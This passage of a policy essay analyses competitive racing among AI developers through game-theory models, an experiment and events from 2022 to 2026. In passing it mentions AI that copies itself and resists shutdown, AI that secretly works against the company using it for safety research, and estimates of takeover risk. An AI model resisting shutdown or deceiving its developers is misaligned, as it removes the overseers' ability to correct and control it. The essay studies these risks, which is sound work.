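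Restraint also depends on how soon each firm learns of the other's progress. If they find out only when a new model goes on sale, one can secretly race and build up a lead before the other reacts. Between the thresholds, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. Information helps here because firms that keep watching each other can check that a rival has really slowed down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information made things worse because teams choose their level of safety once and can use the information only to work out how much safety to cut.

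Firms also need some trust in each other to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, and that news of a stop takes time to arrive. With low trust, the firms race until disaster, even if each would stop at once if the other did. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news can make things worse when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

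The safety movement can also affect competitive pressure by changing how much labs trust each other. If people who worry about AI warn one lab that its rival is reckless, they may be right, but the warning also makes that lab less willing to slow down.

### How a nearer prize changes behaviour

Safe behaviour also depends on how far away the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that earn a little in every round of development and win a large prize if they finish first. A team that skips safety work avoids the cost of that work and develops faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

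When the prize is near, it is worth far more than the earnings along the way, so speed matters most. If skipping safety makes a team s times as fast, then:

- the teams as a group do better by being safe if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s;
- safe behaviour spreads by itself only if that risk is above 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two, all the teams would be better off if they all acted safely, but they end up acting unsafely because one unsafe team among safe ones takes the whole prize. Above 78%, they act safely without being told to. Below 33%, the teams as a group gain from taking the risk, though the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. With more than two teams, the middle range widens because it is more likely that at least one team will act unsafely.

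When the prize is distant, regular earnings matter more, and a team has more to lose from a setback than to gain from speed. At a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe teams come to dominate if the prize is near, but safe teams do if it is distant. Teams can even be too cautious for their own good. A rule that suits one situation may therefore do harm in the other.

Gan finds something similar for the takeoff period. When he holds the pull of the prize constant, labs spend 33% of their computing power on capability research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, and 95% if it lasts nine months. Shortening the takeoff therefore removes months and also makes the labs race harder through the months that remain.

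An action can also affect how near people think the prize is, which matters because teams can act only on what they believe. Han and colleagues leave that question for later work. Christiano and Habryka both thought ChatGPT brought AGI closer by weeks. If it persuaded executives that AGI was ten years away instead of thirty, it could have greatly affected competitive pressure even if it barely changed the date.

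### An experiment with real people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment on a race of this kind, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and used the choices of 338 in their main analysis. The participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

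Whoever had gone further won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

When the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over an average race of nine rounds, compared with about 7 each if both always chose Unsafe. But players still had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. A player who did so just once in nine rounds, against someone who always chose Safe, would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 units.

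The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

The other findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, because two reckless players will look as if they are copying each other. The planned analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had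 just chosen Safe, and that could be chance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. So people who fall behind may take more risks in some circumstances, but this experiment doesn't establish that as a general rule.

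It also left out the main danger, which is that a reckless rival could ruin everyone else. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so people might have been more willing to let the other side take the risk than they would be in a race that could kill everyone.

### Racing without the incentives of a race

The models assume that developers know what is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that people can race even when the incentives don't reward racing. Chess champions who play fierce chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, for example, have chosen the wrong strategy. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and owning the biggest one doesn't make a city safer.

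Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others in order to go fast. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, because they assume the rivals are committed to winning. Both justifications hold only if going fast is in a developer's selfish interest.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk of disaster depends on the enmity between teams, which is how bad a safe victory by one team would be for the other, from 0 (as good as its own victory) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and the true enmity is also 0.2, the leader has no reason to cut safety, and there is no risk of disaster. But if both teams wrongly believe that losing would be as bad as a disaster, they act as if the enmity were 1, and the risk rises to 80%. All of that risk comes from the kind of mistake Grace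 fears.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows more clearly when her objection holds. She is wrong about the incentives when the hazard is low, because racing is then a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. She is right when the hazard is very high, and two firms that race forever are then making a mistake. Between these levels, each firm's best response is to match its rival, whether the rival races or paces. In that range, we can't infer from the fact that firms are racing whether they would also be willing to stop together.

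Real incentives to race don't justify giving up on coordination. In Gan's model, each of the three labs is right to race if the others do, but the expected value of each lab's reward would be about 3.3 times as high under the common rule. Each lab's chance of surviving to collect its reward would rise from 25% to 94%, while receiving it 51 months later would reduce its value by only about 12%.

The experiment also gives Grace some support. If people chose carefully according to their incentives, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% should have made them act more safely, but it made no visible difference. They seem to have paid more attention to what the other player was doing. However, the researchers didn't design the experiment to detect a small effect, and people playing for £2 may think less carefully than a company does.

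Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such answers are easy to give, but if both men meant them, their labs are racing mainly because neither can be sure that the others would stop.

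## How a more careful leader could lower risk, and when it would not

If no company can be sure that its rivals would stop, who is in front matters more, because a careful company with a long enough lead could stop even if they didn't. In case A the risk was 15 points lower when a careful lab arrived first, but that figure was only an assumption. A real company would have to achieve that reduction through how it used its position.

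### What a careful company could do

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, makes the best-known case for having such a company. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he lists a "successful, careful AI lab" among four things that could lower the risk of AI escaping human control. He discloses that his wife is president and co-founder of Anthropic and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

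He expects the biggest benefit from a lead of several months. The first company to build roughly human-level AI could use it for safety research before anyone else had anything like it. If that research failed, the AI might still help demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade other companies and governments. It could also help with defence, for example by designing better ways to monitor other developers.

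All of this requires the company to trust its own AI with the work. Karnofsky thinks making human-level AI safe could be easy or "fiendishly hard". If it is hard, the company may be giving its most important research to an AI that is working against it.

A lead also helps a company accept the alignment tax. Suppose safety work slows its progress by 10%. It then loses about three days of its lead every month, so a three-month lead lasts 30 months. If safety work slows it by 50%, the same lead lasts six months. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect the lead to run out sooner. Whoever gets ahead attracts more investment and has better AI to help build the next version, so a small difference in speed grows. In the post's more hopeful scenario, safeguards slow a company so little that luck and individual breakthroughs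 can still put a careful company in front. Safety methods that slow development less can therefore affect who leads as well as how safe the leader's AI is.

Other benefits don't require a lead. Karnofsky thinks a careful company that is only "moderately competitive" could earn money for safety work and train people who later become influential in government or at other companies. It could also set norms, because rivals find it much easier to copy a practice that already works, such as a way to protect AI systems from theft, than to invent one. If several leading companies adopt a voluntary safety standard, refusing to join starts to look odd, and companies that refuse may have trouble attracting staff and customers. A government that later decides to regulate AI may hire the people who run the standard and copy its rules. Karnofsky admits that companies could find ways around such a standard,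 but he thinks it could still change what they do.

Governments may also listen to a careful company, because it knows the technology and would give up money by slowing down. A reader who criticized Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI* for leaving out politics cited the effect that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, had when they began to warn about AI in public. But neither man ran an AI company, so the example suggests that credibility matters more than being ahead in AI development.

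Influence over norms and politics could justify keeping a careful company near the frontier, but the strongest reason for it to be first is that it might need to stop development.

### Three months to do six months' work

Suppose a careful company builds an AI in January that it shouldn't improve further until it has done six months of safety work. Its nearest rival will have an equally capable AI in April and doesn't plan to do that work. If the company stops until July, the rival has three months to get ahead by improving an unsafe AI. If the company stops only until April, the rival doesn't get ahead, but the company has done only half the work.

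Doing half the safety work could reduce the danger a lot or not at all. If the work consists of many separate fixes, researchers can start with the most useful ones, and three months may remove more than half the danger. If the work gives no protection until it is finished, like a dam, the company will have used up its lead without getting any safer.

The table shows how other changes would affect the company's position.

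| Situation | Lead, in months | Safety work left, in months | Shortfall, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The company does two months of the work in advance, on weaker AI | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| AI makes safety research twice as fast | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The rival agrees to wait three months | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The company notices the danger a month late | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| The rival steals the AI in January | 0 | 6 | 6 |

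For the company to finish the work before anyone passes it, four things have to be true:

- its lead is at least as long as the remaining safety work;
- it recognises that it has reached the dangerous stage;
- it is willing to stop;
- no rival overtakes it sooner than it expected.

*Stopping dangerous AI*, a post about how AI companies should behave, similarly says that how much developers slow down near the end depends on how far ahead the safety-conscious developers are and how well the leading developers coordinate. A company with a short lead can therefore still get a long pause if its rivals cooperate.

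The dangerous stage is hard to recognise. One of Karnofsky's readers asked how a company that had been racing to stay ahead would know when to switch to safety. Karnofsky shared the concern. He thought people who were constantly thinking about the risks should in theory be able to decide, but that standards agreed in advance would make a pause more likely. Under one example in his playbook, once an AI seems able to survive on its own, perhaps by making thousands of copies of itself and resisting attempts to shut it down, the company must not release it or build a much larger one without strong evidence that it is secure and safe. Writing down a limit like this leaves a company less room to reinterpret the evidence when its lead is at stake.

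Stopping too early also wastes the lead. In 2023, Stein-Perlman rated a joint slowdown by all the leading companies "great" if it came late in AI development and "bad" if it came immediately. An immediate slowdown would let developers further back close the gap, leaving the leaders less able to slow down when it mattered.

A company may also recognise the danger and still be unwilling to stop. Karnofsky points out that until AI is capable of ending humanity, a company can always argue that it has to move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the people building AI increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but believe that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

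The risk of being overtaken depends partly on when the company stops, because progress speeds up. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab at full speed covers about 4% of the capability scale in the first three months and about half of it in the last three. A company with a three-month lead therefore has an AI hardly better than its rival's at the beginning, but by the end its AI surpasses human experts in every field while its rival's is halfway up the scale. Even then, the rival needs only three months to catch up.

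A careful leader could lose its lead overnight if its AI were stolen. Karnofsky thinks good security could make stealing a finished AI difficult and unreliable, even for a government. The thieves might also need much of the surrounding software and working methods to get the full benefit. If an attempt takes months, the leader may keep enough of its lead to finish its safety work.

### A pause that ends when the rival catches up

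A leader that cares only about profit may sometimes pause too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a strategy for two firms in which the one behind always develops at full speed. The leader keeps developing until it is a certain distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both firms wait for safety to catch up and then advance at its pace.

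The pause uses up the lead, so its value to the leader depends on what the rival does next. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' full speed, and the leader starts level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. The leader slows to the pace of safety and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay out of danger permanently.

If the leader slows down but the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only a short period of safety before it has to race again, now without a lead. Its expected payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. A profit-seeking leader therefore keeps racing for a gain of about 1.5%.

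A careful company would probably give up 1.5% of its profits for some extra safety. But in this case it would only get a brief delay, because the danger returns as soon as the race resumes. Lasting safety depends on how the rival responds, although the leader's character affects whether it offers to stop in the first place.

The leader won't pause if safety is too far behind, because catching up would take so long that the firm would give up a lot of growth while still exposed to the danger of the AI it already has. So a careful leader may need to slow down well before safety falls so far behind that a profit-seeking leader would no longer want to.

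### When only one lab slows down

Gan estimates how much one lab can lower the risk by holding back while its two rivals act in their own interest. When all three race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and the risk is 75%. The table shows the risk when one lab cuts that share to the common rule's 0.06%, or to a less extreme level.

| Slower lab's share of computing power for capability research | Rivals' share | Risk if only one lab slows down | Risk if all three do |
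|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab that slows down to the level of the common rule therefore achieves only 27% of what the rule would, partly because the lab accounts for only a third of the danger to begin with. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. So the lab's own restraint accounts for about 14 of the 18 points by which the risk falls, and its rivals' response accounts for about four.

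The rivals slow down in this example, but they wouldn't always. When one lab drops back, the other two face a closer contest with each other, which encourages them to hurry. Each also has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution. In Gan's main case, the two effects cancel out for a small slowdown, and the second is stronger for a large one. With four labs and the same prize, the rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

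We can't learn the value of a careful leader from Gan's result, because his labs are identical and, at the same speed, their AIs are equally dangerous. His slower lab also differs from the careful leader Karnofsky wants. It puts the usual 5% of its computing power into safety, uses all the computing power it saves to serve customers, and has no safety discoveries to share with its rivals. If it put the saved computing power into safety research and published the results, the risk might fall further, although the rivals would probably use some of the extra safety to go faster.

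Even without those benefits, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be a large achievement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that limited or temporary restraint can still make a significant difference. Gan's figures support that, as long as everyone else doesn't use the slower lab as a reason to postpone a common rule.

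### Would a careful company make the others hurry?

A reader named Simeon objected to Karnofsky's proposal, arguing that a careful company near the frontier would make the race worse. Its products would pressure the front-runner to release something better, which would speed up the whole field. In 2023 Simeon guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI three to five months closer, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

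Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic put some competitive pressure on OpenAI, but expected it to be small in a field with many competitors. Simeon answered that there weren't many. At the time, he saw almost nobody else with products as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so he thought OpenAI could have taken longer over each release without Anthropic.

They also disagreed about how much an earlier release brings transformative AI forward. Karnofsky doubted that releasing a product some months early would make transformative AI arrive equally early. He argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable when it came out, and the established companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed in between. His reasoning is close to that of Christiano, who expected the field to make up most of any delay. Simeon thought the early release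 could bring AI forward by more than the months gained, because it attracted money and talent sooner.

Simeon also objected on political grounds. He expected even a careful company to oppose rules that would slow it down substantially, because it would have trouble attracting the investors and staff it needs if it said loudly that everyone should slow down until AI is proven safe. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since leading companies in other industries have often supported regulation that slows them down, and a rule that binds every company needn't put any one of them at a disadvantage.

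Simeon preferred public campaigns, modelled on those for animal welfare, to make AI companies slow down. Stein-Perlman's warning applies to these too, because a campaign that slows only the companies most willing to listen may let the others take the lead. Karnofsky considers this a serious risk of voluntary standards as well, but he hopes that less careful companies would find it harder to attract talent and customers, which would slow them down or lead them to adopt their own standards.

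His opinion also depended on the date. In mid-2022 he was considerably more negative about the idea of a careful AI company, because he worried about the kind of acceleration Simeon described. By 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and he thought one more company could add much less acceleration, though he said he remained ambivalent. His change of mind matches the arithmetic of case A, in which joining a crowded race near its end is easier to justify than starting one. His argument therefore can't be used to defend the founding of the earlier companies.

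### How much safer could a leader be?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argues that a better leader would not help much. It believes that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so anyone who builds it with anything like present methods will cause disaster. MIRI therefore wants governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

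If MIRI is right, a more careful leader would barely lower the risk. Suppose the risk is 99% if an ordinary developer leads and 98% if a careful one does. A careful lab with a one-in-four chance of leading would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Losing even a little time could outweigh that, especially if governments might have used the time to agree on a halt.

Karnofsky disagrees with MIRI about whether AI at roughly the human level would almost inevitably have ambitious aims of its own that conflict with ours, a question he discussed with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. He finds such aims plausible but doesn't expect them by default. He also thinks it less likely than not that AI will become so powerful so quickly that people never get to work with safe human-level systems. If there is a stage at which AI can do useful safety research and people can still control it,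 a careful company with a lead has time to use AI for that research. Otherwise, the only useful thing it can do with its lead is try to persuade others to stop.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects safety efforts to greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimates that risk under five levels of effort and support for safety, from 7% with the most support (Plan A) to 75% with almost no dedicated effort (Plan E). In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power to reduce the risk and tries to get enough useful research done to hand the work over safely to AI.

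The better plans also require more support from outside the company, so the 68-point range doesn't measure the effect of a careful leader alone. The figures are also one researcher's judgements rather than measurements. But a company's leaders have a lot of control over whether it has a serious safety effort, a small, under-resourced safety team or nothing at all. Greenblatt concludes that safety work should mainly aim to make Plans C and D go better, and he particularly emphasises the people who work at AI companies and run them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for what a responsible frontier company should do in a Plan C world.

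### The Saviour's Trap

A company that thinks it is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to reach dangerous AI first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls this the Saviour's Trap. In its model, two developers decide whether to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. A catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose a company thinks its own AI would be safe with probability p and its rival's with probability q. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and a catastrophe would cost the company D. If it deploys, it can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. If its rival deploys, it can expect −(1 − q)D. The difference is:

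- gain from deploying first = pV − I + D(p − q)

If the two developers are equally safe, the last term is zero, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on which of them wants to go first. Each would suffer the same harm whichever went first. If the company believes it is safer, the last term is positive and grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium".

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100, and the company thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe. Counting its expected losses from a catastrophe, it should deploy only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. If it thinks its rival's AI is just as safe, competition lowers that threshold to 12.5. If it thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, the threshold falls to zero, so the company would deploy an AI that earned it nothing. If a catastrophe cost 200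 instead, the company would be willing to pay to go first, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe can be the most eager to deploy.

This is rational if the company is right about its rival and the rival is about to deploy. The formula only compares going first with letting the rival go first. It leaves out the possibility that both wait, so a company that relies on it has to be confident that its rival won't wait.

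The other danger is that a careful company loses its advantage by hurrying. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a rival would deploy after 12 months with a 70% chance of being safe, and a careful company learns 25% faster. After 12 months, the careful company would have a 78% chance. If it deploys more than about two and a half months earlier to win, its chance falls below 70%, and the world would have been better off if the less careful company had led.

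Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of several AI companies. On his reading, Amodei wants to be at the frontier to have more influence over the industry's safety standards, Musk founded xAI to counter his competitors' misaligned AI, and Altman presents American AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. They can't all be running the safest company, but if each acts on the belief that he is, all of them, including whoever is right, deploy earlier than they otherwise would.

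Knowing more about rivals would solve only part of the problem. If a company can verify that its rival is years from deployment, it can take its time. But Tan expects such information to be dangerous near the end of the race, when a company that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe AI.

### What would justify the belief

A company's claim to be safer is weak evidence, because a reckless company would probably say the same. Suppose one company in three is careful, and that 95% of careful companies and 90% of the others would claim to be. Hearing the claim raises the chance that a company is careful from 33% to only 35%. Suppose also that 60% of careful companies would delay a profitable product by six months to fix a safety problem, but only 10% of the others would. Seeing a company do that raises the chance from 33% to 75%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate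 why giving up profit for safety is stronger evidence than a statement.

A careful lab also has to be safer by a large enough margin. In case A, it had to be ten points safer than an ordinary lab to make up for the time the world lost, before counting any extra competitive pressure. Nobody can measure a ten-point difference in the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but outside evaluators could at least give different companies' models the same tests for dangerous behaviour and inspect how each company responds when a model fails.

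A safety difference between developers may not last. In 2023, one of Karnofsky's readers argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were much safer than DeepMind because they relied on language models, which the reader thought were less likely to develop their own goals than systems trained by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made heavy use of trial-and-error training too, so that argument mostly no longer applies.

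Karnofsky says he sees no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a company's leaders, but he thinks the common view of which companies are relatively responsible is somewhat informative. Outsiders can rely less on their judgement of the leaders if someone else, such as a regulator or an independent board, has the power to make the company stop. A useful check for insiders is to write down in advance what evidence would convince them that a rival was safer, and what they would then do to help it stay ahead.

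## What happened to pressure and leadership from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Exactly four years later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for shared limits on AI development, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported. Between those dates, the leading companies nearly always had a rival close behind, so their record shows how they behave under competitive pressure and how long any of them can keep a lead. It is harder to tell how much the safety movement caused that behaviour, because companies that only wanted customers would have done some of the same things.

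### Google and Microsoft respond to ChatGPT

Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but had let only a limited number of outsiders try it. Three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", because people might ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. In January 2023 the newspaper described Google's plan to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, which included a fast-track review called the Green Lane. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

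The Green Lane is the best evidence here of an effect on competitive pressure. By speeding up review, a company accepted less caution because a competitor had launched a product. Extra spending on AI is weaker evidence because it could have come from excitement about a new market. It also mainly affects the date, which Christiano and Habryka thought ChatGPT moved by weeks.

Google and Microsoft were competing over search advertising, which gave them a reason to compete in AI that didn't depend on the safety movement. The movement contributed by helping to create OpenAI, the company that prompted them to act. Other companies had already released public chatbots before ChatGPT. Meta released one in August 2022, and two former Google researchers who had worked on LaMDA opened Character.AI to the public that September. Neither product caused a code red at Google, which suggests that a rival would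 have needed something about as good and as easy to use as ChatGPT to have the same effect.

Anthropic trained such a model, the first version of Claude, in the spring of 2022. It explained the following year that it had kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic held back until another company with safety-minded founders released a chatbot, then released Claude in March 2023. As in the earlier example of several teams that could each have launched a chatbot, one team's decision to wait delayed the race by months at most, because another team was ready.

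### Less time for testing

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its main safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

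OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests, which could explain part of the change. A model that improves only slightly on the last one may also need less new testing. But automated tests check for known dangers, so they can't fully replace two months in which testers might find something unexpected. The reports cover only one company and come largely from unnamed insiders. Competition probably did cut testing time at OpenAI, but the reports don't show how much this raised the risk.

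Outside testing became more common over the same years. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, evaluators including METR and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Anthropic's newest models before their release in November 2026. METR began as part of a research group that Christiano founded, so the movement deserves some of the credit. A company that wanted only to reassure its customers would probably have paid for security tests, but would have had less reason to test whether a model might resist human control.

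### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, based on an idea that METR had helped to develop. The company promised to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Karnofsky had hoped that a careful company would encourage this kind of copying, and companies probably would not have set limits on loss of control so early if nobody had been arguing for them.

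The same policies allowed the companies to loosen their requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 version that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that the danger had really changed, announce the decision publicly and make sure the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

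The argument for such a clause is stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company offers an unprotected model that can help design a weapon, a criminal will use that one, so strict safeguards elsewhere protect few people. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, a second unsafe AI adds to the danger, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify weakening safeguards. The clause could also lead companies to keep weakening their safeguards, because once one does, others can cite it as a reason to do the same.

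In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would hold back development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is sensible by Stein-Perlman's reasoning, because a careful company that stops alone gives up its place to less careful ones. But the pledge had been one of the best reasons to believe that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. In the University of Chicago researchers' model, competitors slow down only in response to a commitment they find convincing, and a company that withdraws a promise when it becomes hard to keep makes its next promise less convincing.

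The movement can take credit for Anthropic's original pledge, and commercial rivalry is the obvious explanation for why the company dropped it. Anthropic's later conduct doesn't quite fit either version of the policy. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, even though its lead was small and the pledge no longer applied.

### Seven weeks at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and that the lead had changed hands 17 times by the middle of 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months. According to Epoch AI's release dates, Google's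 Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later.

The seven-week figure is for individual models. A company can stay in first place for longer by replacing its own best model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro followed o3, so the figure sometimes understates a company's lead over its rivals. That lead is still short compared with the six months of safety work in the earlier example.

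The gaps in score are small too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. The highest score has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress. The gap is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model can be almost three points wide, as it is for o1. On programming tests alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra.

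By late November 2026 newer models had replaced both of them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the releases:

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.
- Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and two more Gemini models over the following eight days.
- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lead depended on how long users let the model think. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Fable 5.2 was level with its rivals at 62 points on its second-highest setting. The leader also varied by test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first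 on their test of 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, although they found it bad at software engineering.

| Test | Leader in November 2026 | How secure the lead was |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | A tie at its second-highest setting |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra had 65.5%, and OpenAI replaced it eight days later |
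| AutomationBench (business tasks) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Fable 5.2 had 51.4% |
| GDPx (11 valuable fields) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Weak in software engineering |

Anthropic itself published the results on FrontierSWE and AutomationBench. Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That includes the two at the top of Epoch's index, which are apparently Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, judging by the title.

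### What such a short lead allows

A company with a seven-week lead can stop for seven weeks, or work 10% more slowly for about 70, before its rivals catch up. So a careful company can do some extra safety work as it goes along, but it can't pause for half a year near the end unless the others pause too or its lead has grown by then.

Public rankings may understate the leader's lead, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic was further ahead that spring than its public products suggested. Outsiders can't check how large such hidden leads are. These leads matter most once AI does much of the research, because a company can then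 use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Because the lead changes often, chance will also partly determine which of the leading companies is ahead when the dangerous systems arrive. A careful company that stays near the frontier has a fair chance of leading at that moment but can't count on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the November rankings, and safety-minded people helped to found or fund the AI laboratories of all three (in Google's case, DeepMind). The movement has therefore probably changed who leads, compared with a world in which Google Brain and Microsoft had carried on alone. This doesn't show that the new leaders are more careful than Google Brain and Microsoft would have been, because we can't observe how those two would have behaved without the movement.

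The United States' lead over China has been longer and steadier than any American company's lead over the others. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. If the American companies agreed to slow down together, they could do so for longer before a Chinese company caught up than any one of them could alone before an American rival did.

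### Grading the companies

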